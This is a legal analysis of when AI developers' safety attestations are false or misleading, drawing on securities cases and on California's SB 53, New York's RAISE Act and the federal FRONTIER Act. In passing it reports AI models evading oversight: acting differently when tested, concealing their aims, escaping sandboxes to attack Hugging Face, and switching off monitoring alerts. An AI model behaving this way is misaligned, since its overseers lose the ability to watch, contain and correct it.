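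Other researchers in the same survey answered a narrower question, about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Either the two groups happened to differ or, more plausibly, many of the answers depended on how the question was worded.

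The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of debate among the participants did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

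A 2025 study by the same institute is closer to what a developer would have to certify. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to about 0.4%.

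Experts may disagree partly because some know the arguments better than others. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The least worried participants were also the least familiar with such ideas. That does not show that they were wrong, but a court deciding what a reasonable expert could think would want to know whether the expert had studied the subject.

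None of these surveys could show that a particular certification was false. They asked about AI in general, often over many decades, while the officer is certifying one model in its current form. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of extinction this century could therefore reasonably sign for this year's model. Most of the surveys also asked about extinction, whereas "catastrophic risk" in California's law starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, so someone who doubts AI will cause extinction could still reasonably refuse to sign over the risk of a cyberattack that kills 60 people.

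### Why model tests can understate the risk

An officer would rely mainly on tests of the model, which are more relevant than surveys. These tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are much less reliable for showing that it lacks one. People who use the model after release have more time than the testers, and they can connect it to other software or, if they have a copy of it, retrain it. A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested.

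Rare failures are hard to find even with honest models and skilled testers. If 3,000 attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, about 1,000 of a million similar attempts after release would succeed. Most would probably do little harm, but the testers would have no direct evidence about the worst of them. The calculation also assumes that attempts after release resemble those in the test, but determined attackers will look for methods the testers did not try.

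Tests can also overstate risk. A model that answers difficult questions about viruses may be of little use to someone who has no laboratory or can't carry out the steps. This makes the officer more uncertain, since the risk could be higher or lower than the tests indicate, and she cannot treat clean results as a measurement of it.

### Whether disagreement protects the officer

A judgment about catastrophic risk can be objectively wrong even though experts' estimates run from well under 1% to more than 10%. A developer who used that disagreement to argue otherwise would be taking *AseraCare* too far. The Eleventh Circuit protected doctors who had formed a reasonable view of a particular patient's records, and it said that a doctor could not disregard the patient's condition. Likewise, general disagreement about AI would not excuse an officer who certified a model after every team that tested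 it had found that it could help a novice make a weapon and that its safeguards did not work. The relevant range of opinion is that of qualified people who have seen the evidence on that model, and it may be much narrower than the range in a survey.

Expert disagreement alone should not make a certification false. If nobody could honestly certify that a risk is reasonable while experts are so divided, every certification would be false, including one for a model that is harmless. Doctors have to make prognoses that other doctors will disagree with, and Medicare's rules allow for that.

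The disagreement does count against claims of certainty and against precise numbers. "Testing has established that this model poses no unreasonable risk" would be hard to defend if the tests had the usual limits. An officer who certifies that the annual risk is below 1 in 10,000 needs evidence that can distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100. If her test results would probably have been the same at either level of risk, she has claimed more than the evidence supported, even if the number later turns out to be right.

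## Deciding whether omitted evidence made the statement misleading

An officer can hold an honest and defensible opinion about a model and still mislead a regulator by leaving out the evidence against it. *Omnicare* made a speaker liable for omitting facts about the basis of an opinion if the omission misleads a reasonable reader. Applying that rule comes down to three questions:

1. What would a reasonable reader assume the opinion was based on?
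2. What did the speaker know, or fail to do, that conflicts with that assumption?
3. Did the surrounding text, or anything the reader already knew, correct the impression?

Suppose the officer signs "In our judgment, this model poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm." A regulator would assume that the company tested the model for the most serious risks, that the results broadly supported release, and that someone listened to the safety staff. If the report omits that the outside evaluator advised against release, the regulator is misled about the basis for the judgment. If it omits that one tester out of forty had doubts, the regulator's assumptions are still roughly right, because people expect some disagreement behind any hard judgment.

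The omitted fact also has to be material. In investor cases, the Supreme Court asks whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. For an AI attestation, a court would probably ask the same question about a regulator or a member of the public.

### How much bad news a speaker can leave out

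The drug company Sanofi bought the biotechnology company Genzyme in 2011 and paid part of the price in securities that would be worth more if Genzyme's products met certain targets. One target was for the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve Lemtrada, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, by March 31, 2014.

Genzyme was testing Lemtrada in single-blind trials, in which the patients and their doctors knew who was getting the drug, which can bias the results. FDA staff repeatedly told the company that the design worried them, though they said a very large effect might make up for it. Executives told investors that they expected approval and didn't mention these conversations. When the FDA published its concerns in November 2013, the securities lost more than 60% of their value. The agency rejected the drug the next month, then approved it without asking for new trials in November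 2014, after the deadline had passed.

In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), the Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal of the investors' claims. It saw no serious conflict between the executives' optimism and the FDA's comments, because the FDA had never said that single-blind trials would rule out approval. The investors were also sophisticated and knew, or should have known, that drug companies and the FDA discuss problems throughout a trial. The FDA had publicly said it preferred double-blind trials, and the companies had disclosed that their trials were single-blind. The court concluded that a company need not disclose a fact just because it undermines a projection.

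An AI developer accused of hiding an evaluator's doubts would cite *Tongue*, arguing that regulators already know how limited safety tests are. That argument has some force if the doubts concern those general limits. But regulators have no published guidance like the FDA's from which to infer what an evaluator probably said in private. The FDA was also going to review Lemtrada before it could be sold, whereas neither California nor New York approves a model before release. The developer's own judgment may therefore be the last check, which gives a reader more reason to want the evidence against that judgment.

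In a 2025 case about Cardone Capital, a real estate investment company, the Ninth Circuit revived an investor's claims. According to the investor, the company's founder, Grant Cardone, told people on social media to expect annual returns of about 15%. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had already asked the company to remove that projection from its offering documents because it appeared to have no basis. The company did so, but Cardone kept promoting the figure online without mentioning the objection. Unlike the FDA, which had questioned Sanofi's method but left a route to approval, the SEC's staff had objected to the very number Cardone was advertising.

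The Ninth Circuit had earlier settled which of its fraud cases the *Omnicare* rules apply to in *City of Dearborn Heights v. Align Technology* (2017). Align, the maker of Invisalign braces, bought a scanner company called Cadent for about $190 million and recorded much of the price as goodwill, the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify. A company has to write goodwill down if the business it bought loses value. A pension fund alleged that Align kept reporting the goodwill as intact while knowing that Cadent had inflated its sales before the purchase by pushing extra stock onto distributors. Align later wrote down much of the goodwill.

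The court held that *Omnicare* governs opinions in general securities fraud cases as well as in share offerings. But the pension fund lost, partly because it had not identified the assumptions behind Align's valuation. Without them, nobody could tell whether the facts Align left out conflicted with the basis for its opinion.

Outsiders challenging an AI attestation would often have the same difficulty. If a developer publishes only its conclusion, critics don't know the reasoning behind it, so they can't show that a bad test result undermined that reasoning. Private investors usually can't demand internal documents until their fraud claim has survived a motion to dismiss. A state attorney general can subpoena them before suing, so the state is a much more plausible challenger.

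### Evidence that falls short of proof

A developer may defend leaving out a worrying result by arguing that it was not statistically significant, meaning chance could too easily explain it. The drug company Matrixx made this argument about Zicam, a zinc cold remedy that produced about 70% of its sales.

Between 1999 and 2003, medical researchers told Matrixx about patients who had lost their sense of smell after putting Zicam in their noses. One researcher planned to present ten such cases at a conference, and Matrixx told him he could not use the company's name. Meanwhile, Matrixx told investors to expect rapid growth in revenue. When the press reported that the FDA was looking into complaints, Matrixx called the suggestion that Zicam caused the problem "completely unfounded and misleading". A television program then covered the researcher's findings, and Matrixx's shares fell almost 24%.

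In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously held that even a small number of reports of harm could be material without showing a statistically significant link, rejecting Matrixx's argument. Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted that doctors and regulators regularly act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor might too. Not every report of harm is material, because some people who take any popular drug will fall ill for other reasons. A court therefore has to consider the source, content and context of the reports. The reports about Zicam came from medical professionals, earlier research had linked zinc to loss of smell, and Matrixx allegedly had no study of its own that pointed the other way.

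AI safety studies are often small enough for this to matter. Suppose a developer gives 20 novices access to its model and 20 others only the internet, then asks all of them to plan a difficult laboratory procedure. Six people succeed with the model and two without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about 24% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant.

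The developer could truthfully report that it "found no statistically significant improvement". But the success rate in the study tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the study was too small to show whether the increase was due to chance. The developer would need more than 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of that size. A regulator who read only the developer's sentence might well think the study was evidence of safety. One more sentence giving the two success rates and the number of participants would correct that impression.

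### Silence and half-truths

Leaving something out is misleading only if it distorts something the speaker said. The Supreme Court applied this rule to securities fraud in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024).

A subsidiary of Macquarie stored oil and chemicals in large tanks, many of which held heavy, high-sulfur fuel oil. In 2016, the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule that would sharply limit sulfur in ship fuel from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its reports to investors. In February 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the fuel oil had declined, and its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investment fund, sued, arguing that SEC regulations had required Macquarie to discuss known trends like this one.

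Sotomayor, again writing for a unanimous Court, held that failing to disclose required information does not by itself violate Rule 10b-5(b), the SEC rule that investors most often use to sue for fraud. The rule bans untrue statements, as well as omissions that make other statements misleading. She compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them only that he had dessert. Macquarie could be liable only if its silence had made something it said misleading, and the Court did not decide when that happens.

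By the same logic, a developer tells a half-truth if it writes that it "tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks" without having tested for biological ones, but not if it leaves biological weapons out of a blog post about its model's coding ability.

*Macquarie* gives less protection where the law penalizes silence. Section 11, the law at issue in *Omnicare*, covers both half-truths and the omission of facts that a company had to include in its offering documents. California's SB 53 similarly penalizes large developers that fail to publish a compliant report, and the maximum penalty is the same as for a false statement. If a developer leaves its risk assessment out of the report altogether, the attorney general does not need to prove that anybody was misled.

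SB 53 allows developers to remove information from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped a tester make a pathogen could itself be dangerous. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. If a developer writes "we have withheld the results of one biological evaluation for public safety reasons," readers know that something is missing. But the developer would still mislead them if the withheld result was alarming and the next sentence was "our biological evaluations raised no significant concerns."

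Sometimes the surrounding text supplies enough of the omitted information to keep a statement from being misleading. In *Sneed v. Talphera* (2025), investors sued a drug company for fraud over the slogan "Tongue and Done", which advertised an opioid tablet that dissolves under the tongue. The FDA had objected that the slogan made a tightly controlled drug sound too simple to give. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the suit's dismissal because a reasonable investor would have read the slogan together with the fuller information around it. An AI developer could make the same argument about a confident headline above a frank report, but the argument is weaker if the qualification is hundreds of pages away or in another document that few readers of the headline would open.

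### Warnings about things that have already happened

Companies often try to protect themselves by listing what could go wrong. The list can mislead if one of those things has already happened.

In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned investors that a failure to prevent improper access to user data "could result in the loss or misuse of such data". Facebook had known for more than a year that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data about its users through a personality quiz. The scale of this became public in March 2018, and Facebook's share price fell sharply. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

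In 2023, the Ninth Circuit let the investors' claims about this warning go forward. Facebook had argued that the warning was about harm to its business, and that it did not then know the episode would cause such harm. The majority thought a reader would still have thought the misuse of data had not yet happened. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented on this point, reading the passage as a warning about what misuse could do to Facebook's business, not as a promise that nobody had ever misused the data. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, which left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place.

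The Second Circuit took a similar view in August 2025, when it revived part of a suit against the exercise bike maker Peloton. Peloton had warned that it might end up with excess inventory if it misjudged demand, but investors alleged that the excess was already accumulating. The Sixth Circuit was more sympathetic to companies in a 2015 decision about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, reasoning that readers understand risk warnings to be about the future. That decision was unpublished, so it does not bind later panels.

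Bumatay has a point about how people read these lists. Nobody who reads that "employees may leave" concludes that no employee has ever left. Likewise, a developer that warns of jailbreaks would mislead few people by omitting last week's, because everyone in the field knows that jailbreaks are common. The Ninth Circuit's rule makes more sense for events that readers would assume are rare. For example, a regulator would understand the warning "our agents could escape their test environment" quite differently if they knew that the agents had already escaped in March.

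### Anthropic's warnings to investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the filing for its initial public offering. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business. In those pages, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern.

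*Omnicare* and Section 11's penalty for omitting required facts both apply directly to a document like this. Section 11 applies to the filing as it stands on the day it takes effect, and companies usually amend their filings before then.

Some of the passages Nolan quotes describe the present. Anthropic wrote that its models already write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It also wrote that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing what they are trying to do, and that bad actors "have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with AI. An investor who read these passages could not easily complain that Anthropic had presented deceptive models or AI-assisted hacking as purely hypothetical.

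Other passages are about what might happen. Anthropic warned that misaligned behavior inside the company could undermine its research, introduce vulnerabilities, or "result in models operating outside of our intended controls". Under the Facebook ruling, that warning would be misleading if a model had already done this in a way that mattered to investors and the filing gave no sign of it. A minor incident that staff noticed and stopped within minutes probably would not make it misleading. The sentence about cyberattacks is about AI in general, so an investor could not learn from it alone whether attackers had used Anthropic's models. But Anthropic publicly reported in November 2025 that a state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool for espionage, and a court would count that report as part of the total mix of information.

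The warnings are long and severe, but that would not excuse a specific omission. A company can warn of human extinction and still mislead investors about a failed security test, because they would have no reason to suspect that failure from a general warning. The extreme warning may even make investors more likely to overlook the ordinary ones. Still, it would be hard to argue from these pages that Anthropic gave investors a falsely comforting picture of AI as a whole.

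The acknowledgment of internal concern is useful to readers because it corrects any assumption that Anthropic's staff all regard the technology as safe. It would do much less to keep a later attestation about a particular model from misleading them if the team that tested that model had objected to its release. An investor could know that some employees worry about AI without knowing that the biosecurity team had voted against releasing this model.

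### California's complaint against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Much of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is about whether the testing was reckless, but Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safe it was. No court has ruled on these allegations.

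Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He says it also claimed to monitor its models robustly and test them in "sandboxes", isolated environments secure enough to stop a model from escaping and doing damage. He alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing, broke its own internal policies, and continued despite evidence that its security could not contain the models. In the weeks before the attack, he alleges, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

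Under the omission test, it matters whether OpenAI's staff ignored the signs of the escapes or missed them. If they saw the signs and ignored them, the company knew facts that conflicted with any later assurance about containment. If they missed the signs, OpenAI could not have disclosed the escapes, and the state would have to argue that the monitoring was too weak to be called robust, which is a claim about the basis for the assurance.

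Bonta also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap alone does not settle whether the public disclosures were misleading. If OpenAI presented the 27 as a full account while knowing of more than 80, it told a half-truth. If it called them the most serious cases, readers would have understood that there were others. A court would also want to know when OpenAI discovered each incident and whether both totals used the same definition of losing control. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give his office detailed information about all the incidents, which makes those questions harder to answer.

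Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Bonta also cites a research report from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These publications can help the state show that earlier assurances were too strong, but they also make it harder to claim that OpenAI kept misleading people on the same points afterward, at least those who read both publications.

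The suit makes no claim under SB 53. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance statute. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the suit on the forum LessWrong, lists claims for deceptive statements, unfair development practices and creating a public nuisance, but none under SB 53. Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation.

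That is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but the older Unfair Competition Law has advantages for the state. It covers misleading statements about any aspect of the business, while SB 53's ban on them covers catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that its assurances about sandboxes were about ordinary security instead. Under the older law, the state only has to show that the statement was likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI knew it was misleading, and there is no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception. California courts have also sometimes counted a separate violation for each person a company misled, so the total penalty could be large.

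OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He described the company's response to the attack as "extensive and transparent", citing its technical reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behavior. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. If other labs have the same problem, that may help OpenAI rebut the claim that its development practices were unusually unfair. It is a weaker answer to the deception claim, because a company can misdescribe a problem that its competitors share. OpenAI's disclosures after July are also not evidence of what readers understood before then.

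### The omissions most likely to matter for AI

Four kinds of missing evidence are likely to come up repeatedly when someone challenges an AI attestation.

| Evidence left out | Omitting it probably misleads if | Omitting it probably doesn't mislead if |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent by the risk team | The people responsible for assessing the risk rejected the conclusion | A few people disagreed and the company considered their reasons |
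| An outside evaluator's higher estimate | The company cites the evaluator as support, or the estimate is above the company's own limit | The evaluator tested an earlier version, and later tests resolved the concern |
| Failed or skipped tests | The reader would assume that the company ran the test and the model passed | The test was exploratory, or the company fixed the problem and properly retested |
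| Past incidents | The controls that the company is relying on failed, and the weakness remains | The incident was minor or irrelevant to the risk, or readers already knew about it |

The number of dissenters matters less than their roles and reasons. A biologist may be the only person at an AI company who can judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work. If she concludes that they would, a report that the company's experts were satisfied is misleading, even if twenty software engineers were satisfied. There is much less to disclose if the whole team agrees on the facts but two members would prefer a lower limit on risk.

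An outside evaluator's estimate can matter even if the company thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose the company puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 20,000, its limit is 1 in 10,000, and the evaluator's estimate is 1 in 500. If the company gives the evaluator only a 5% chance of being right and weights the two estimates accordingly, the average is about 1 in 6,800, which is over the limit. To stay within the limit, the company would have to be more than 97% sure of its own figure. A regulator who saw only "1 in 20,000" could not tell that the conclusion depended on so much confidence.

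Under SB 53, the company may have to mention the evaluator anyway. If it writes that "an independent laboratory assessed the model" just before its own reassuring conclusion, most readers will assume the laboratory agreed. The company must then either report the disagreement or make clear that the conclusion is only its own. The second option is safer than saying nothing, but may not be enough if the laboratory's estimate was far above the limit.

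A developer can mislead by reporting only some of its test results. A model that fails a safety test 60% of the time will still pass at least once in five independent attempts 92% of the time. A developer that runs the test five times and reports only one pass has said something true about that run but given a false picture of the model. A developer that retrains its model on the test questions until it passes, then reports only the pass, also gives a false picture. But a developer doesn't need to list every bug its engineers fixed along the way, provided that the final test used new questions and the developer reports the result fairly.

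Skipped tests are easier to judge if the developer's own framework requires them. A reader who knows the framework requires a cybersecurity evaluation before each release will assume it took place. If the company skipped the evaluation because it ran out of time, it has to say so in the attestation, and it may also have broken SB 53's separate requirement to follow its framework. If the framework doesn't require the test, much depends on whether other developers routinely run it, because courts applying *Omnicare* consider industry customs.

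Past incidents are often difficult to judge because the signer did not know about them. Forlini (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, that OpenAI had flagged two newly disclosed incidents as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. An officer who signed an attestation during those months could not have included an incident that nobody had found. She could still have misled readers by writing "we have had no serious incidents" if the company's monitoring was too poor to support the claim. "We have detected no serious incidents" is more accurate, but a reader would still assume that the company had a reasonable chance of detecting one.

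Once the company finds the incident, it cannot safely repeat the old assurance, because each new report, filing or interview is a new statement that the company has to judge by what it knows that day. Pao and colleagues note that New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A developer could therefore have reported an incident to a regulator while its website still says, as it did last quarter, that its agents have never escaped a test. Courts disagree about whether a company has to update a statement that was accurate when it made it. But if the agents had already escaped when the developer first posted the statement, it was false from the start, and leaving it up after discovering the escape makes it much harder to call the mistake honest.

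## When good faith excuses a wrong judgment

An officer who honestly believes that a model poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm does not commit perjury by swearing to it, even if she is wrong. Her company may still have broken the law. Frontier AI laws and bills excuse some honest mistakes, but they differ on how careful the company must have been and what it must do after discovering the mistake.

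### Why honesty is not enough in California

California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." The "and" means a developer has to meet both conditions. Good faith depends on what the speaker believed and intended, while a statement is reasonable if a careful person in the same position would have made it.

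Suppose an officer reads in a one-page summary that the model gave novices no useful help with biological weapons. She believes it and signs. She never asks how the testers reached that result, so she doesn't learn that they tested the model only with its safeguards on. The company is about to let customers retrain the model, which can remove those safeguards. If her statement proves false or misleading, her sincerity will not excuse the company, because a careful officer would have asked how the model was tested.

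Under *Omnicare*, the same judgment would not be an untrue statement of fact, since she believed it, but it might still mislead investors about its basis.

The exception also bears on whether SB 53 covers honest opinions at all, which California's courts have yet to decide. If the ban covered only lies, legislators would have had no reason to exempt honest statements. That helps the attorney general, but a developer could reply that a ban that left out honest opinions would still need the exception for honest factual errors, such as a miscount of tests.

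The exception covers only statements. Suppose a contractor skips a test that the developer's framework requires and invents the results. The developer has no reason to suspect this and reports that it followed its framework. It can use the exception to defend that report, but SB 53 separately penalizes large developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, even if they acted in good faith.

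### How the exception got into SB 53

An earlier version of California's SB 53 protected employees who reported a developer's false or misleading statements. By July 2025, the bill banned such statements, with no exception for those made in good faith. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from that month by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes amendments that Senator Wiener had accepted. They made the maximum penalty depend on whether the developer knew of the violation and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

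Legislators then narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' objections. The committee's September analysis lists the new good-faith exception among the changes, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The cut was a smaller concession than it sounds, because only a developer that knowingly and dangerously broke the law more than once had faced the $10 million penalty. The maximum for most other false statements went up.

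| False or misleading statement | Maximum under the July amendments | Maximum as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and reasonable | $10,000, or $100,000 if dangerous | None |
| Honest but unreasonable | $10,000, or $100,000 if dangerous | $1 million |
| Knowing, but not dangerous | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, later violations | $10 million | $1 million |

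The final law is therefore better for careful developers than the July version and potentially much worse for careless ones. The penalty still depends on the severity of the violation, so a court could order far less than the maximum for a careless statement that endangered nobody. The July version would also have given a developer 30 days to correct its first such statement without paying anything.

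The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error "risks punishing good-faith developers for technical mistakes", as quoted in the committee's September analysis. They wanted developers to have at least 60 days to fix violations, which the law does not provide. They had a point about paperwork, because the exception does not cover a developer that honestly publishes a required report late or leaves out a required section.

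The New York Legislature adopted almost the same exception when it amended the RAISE Act to cover careless falsehoods as well as knowing ones. It also cut the maximum penalties for violating the act's transparency rules, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. As in California, the exception covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the developer's framework. It would not excuse a developer for giving false information about its owners in the disclosure statement it files with the state.

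### What the exception adds when the law already requires knowledge

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, is more lenient toward careless developers. Section 4(e) bans only knowing inaccuracies and false impressions in a developer's public report, and includes the same exception as the state laws.

The good-faith exception looks redundant, because the ban covers only statements the developer knows are false, and a developer that knows this is rarely acting in good faith. The officer who relied on the one-page summary would probably be safe under this bill, however careless she was.

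But courts try not to read a clause as having no effect, and the exception could matter in a few cases. Unlike the state laws, section 4(e) does not require an inaccuracy to be material. A developer that ran 412 tests and wrote "400" for simplicity has knowingly published a wrong number, but it acted honestly and reasonably. A developer might also describe a dangerous experiment vaguely so that nobody can copy it, knowing that some readers will misunderstand what happened. That could be reasonable unless the vagueness made an alarming result look reassuring.

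The exception could also help a company when an engineer knows that a figure is wrong but the people writing the report don't. If a court attributed the engineer's knowledge to the company, the company could argue that the writers acted honestly and had good reason to trust the figure.

The bill is much stricter about the report that the largest developers would send the Commerce Department after each outside assessment. It sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for a "material misrepresentation or omission" in that report and does not mention knowledge or good faith. A careless sentence that would be lawful in the public report could therefore bring a heavy penalty in this one.

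### SB 1047's duty to report the mistake

Under an early draft of California's SB 1047, dated April 8, 2024, a developer that wrongly certified a model as safe before training it would still count as compliant if it made the error in good faith. The developer did not have to show that the error was reasonable, but it had to report the error to the state within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until it met the bill's full safety requirements.

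SB 53's exception depends on how the developer came to make the mistake, while SB 1047's depended on what the developer did afterward. SB 1047's rule had a clear advantage for public safety, since a developer could not claim good faith while continuing to run a model it knew it had misjudged. But the 30 days ran from the end of training, not from when the developer discovered the error, so a developer that found a dangerous capability on day 31 would have gained nothing under this clause by reporting it.

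By summer the certification was being dropped from the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, proposed eliminating the exemption that had replaced it, and the bill that the legislature passed in August contained neither the certification nor the exemption.

The table compares what happens when the officer's judgment turns out to be materially wrong, under each of the three rules that could apply to a public statement.

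| How the officer reached her judgment | *Omnicare*: untrue statement of fact? | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She believed it after a careful inquiry | No | Excused | No violation |
| She believed it after a careless inquiry | No, though it may mislead about its basis | Not excused | Probably no violation |
| She knew it was wrong | Yes | Not excused | Violation |

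### The equivalent defenses in securities law

Section 11 of the Securities Act, the law at issue in *Omnicare*, also has a defense that requires both honesty and care. Directors, and the banks that sell the shares, can avoid liability for an error in an offering document by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed, on reasonable grounds, that the document was true. The standard is the care that a prudent person would take in managing their own property.

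The company issuing the shares cannot use this defense. Suppose an AI company tells investors that none of its 400 tests found a dangerous capability, but a software bug had hidden 30 failures. The directors may have a defense if they investigated properly, but the company has none, however hard it tried to get the number right. It needs the defense less for honest opinions, which *Omnicare* already protects.

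SB 53 nearly reverses this arrangement. It penalizes the company, not its officers, and the company can plead reasonable care.

The federal safe harbor for forecasts gives more protection, because a company that attaches meaningful warnings does not have to show that its forecast was reasonable. But Congress excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not use the safe harbor for predictions in its October filing.

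An older Securities and Exchange Commission regulation, Rule 175, does cover such filings. It protects financial projections and statements of management's plans unless someone shows that the company made them without a reasonable basis or in bad faith. The rule is the closest match in securities law to SB 53's exception, but a prediction about whether a model will contribute to a catastrophe might not qualify as a financial projection or a statement of plans.

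### What makes a judgment reasonable

No court appears to have decided what makes a statement about catastrophic AI risk reasonable. The section 11 cases are a useful guide, and the best known is *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.*, which a federal court in New York decided in 1968.

BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public in 1961 with a prospectus that exaggerated its orders and did not mention that many customers were behind on their payments. It was bankrupt the next year. The banks' lawyers had asked BarChris's managers sensible questions, but accepted the answers without reading the contracts and other records that would have contradicted them. Judge McLean held that the banks should have made some reasonable attempt to verify the answers. He also found that an accountant at the company's auditor had been "too easily satisfied with glib answers".

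An officer certifying an AI model cannot rerun every test, but she can ask which version the testers used, how long they had, and what they couldn't try. She can also read a sample of the failures herself. She should check more thoroughly when the potential harm is greater or when the conclusion depends on a single experiment.

The people she relies on must be competent to answer the specific question they are asked. An excellent cybersecurity team may know little about growing viruses. Independence matters too, because an evaluator whose next contract depends on a favorable result has a reason to be lenient. An employee can still be a reasonable source, especially one who knows the model far better than any outsider and has nothing to gain from its release.

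Reasonableness also depends on how the officer handles disagreement. Like Connecticut's law, SB 53 requires large developers to share anonymous internal reports of serious danger with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer who has someone qualified investigate a specific warning and then rejects it may have acted reasonably even if the warning proves correct, but an officer who never replied to it is much harder to defend.

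Sarah Abrams, who heads claims at the insurer Baleen Specialty, expects SB 53 to put more pressure on boards to document their oversight, respond to warning signs and get independent reviews. As with proof of honest belief, reasons written down before the release are better evidence than the same reasons given in court two years later. But companies can write records for show, and even a 200-page file may not show good faith if nobody in it ever considers delaying the release.

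Developers will probably cite time pressure as one of the "circumstances". That is a good argument if a company had to replace a model within hours because attackers were exploiting it, but a poor one if the company chose the release date itself and could have waited a week for the missing results.

### Relying on lawyers and auditors

In *BarChris*, most of the directors successfully defended relying on the figures the auditor had certified, because they had no reason to doubt them. Some defendants also argued that the whole prospectus was the work of experts because lawyers had drafted it. But a lawyer who writes down what a company says has not verified it, and McLean rejected the argument.

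Relying on an expert becomes unreasonable when there are obvious signs of trouble. The telecommunications company WorldCom hid billions of dollars of expenses in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved. The banks that sold WorldCom's bonds argued that they could trust audited figures. In 2004, Judge Denise Cote refused to dismiss the claims against them, partly because WorldCom had reported much lower costs relative to its revenue than AT&T and Sprint had. A jury could decide that this difference should have led the banks to question the figures.

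An AI officer might face a similar warning sign if an outside laboratory reported that a new model had failed every hacking test, even though the company's previous, weaker model had passed 40% of them. The most likely explanation is that something went wrong with the tests. An officer who cites the result as evidence of safety without questioning it would have trouble showing that she acted reasonably, even if the laboratory is well respected.

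Lawyers can reasonably tell an officer what "catastrophic risk" means in SB 53 or whether a sentence is likely to mislead, but not whether the safeguards work. Courts generally give weight to legal advice only if the client told the lawyer all the important facts, asked about the specific conduct and followed the answer in good faith. The company usually has to reveal the advice as well, which may hurt its case if the lawyer also recommended testing again before signing.

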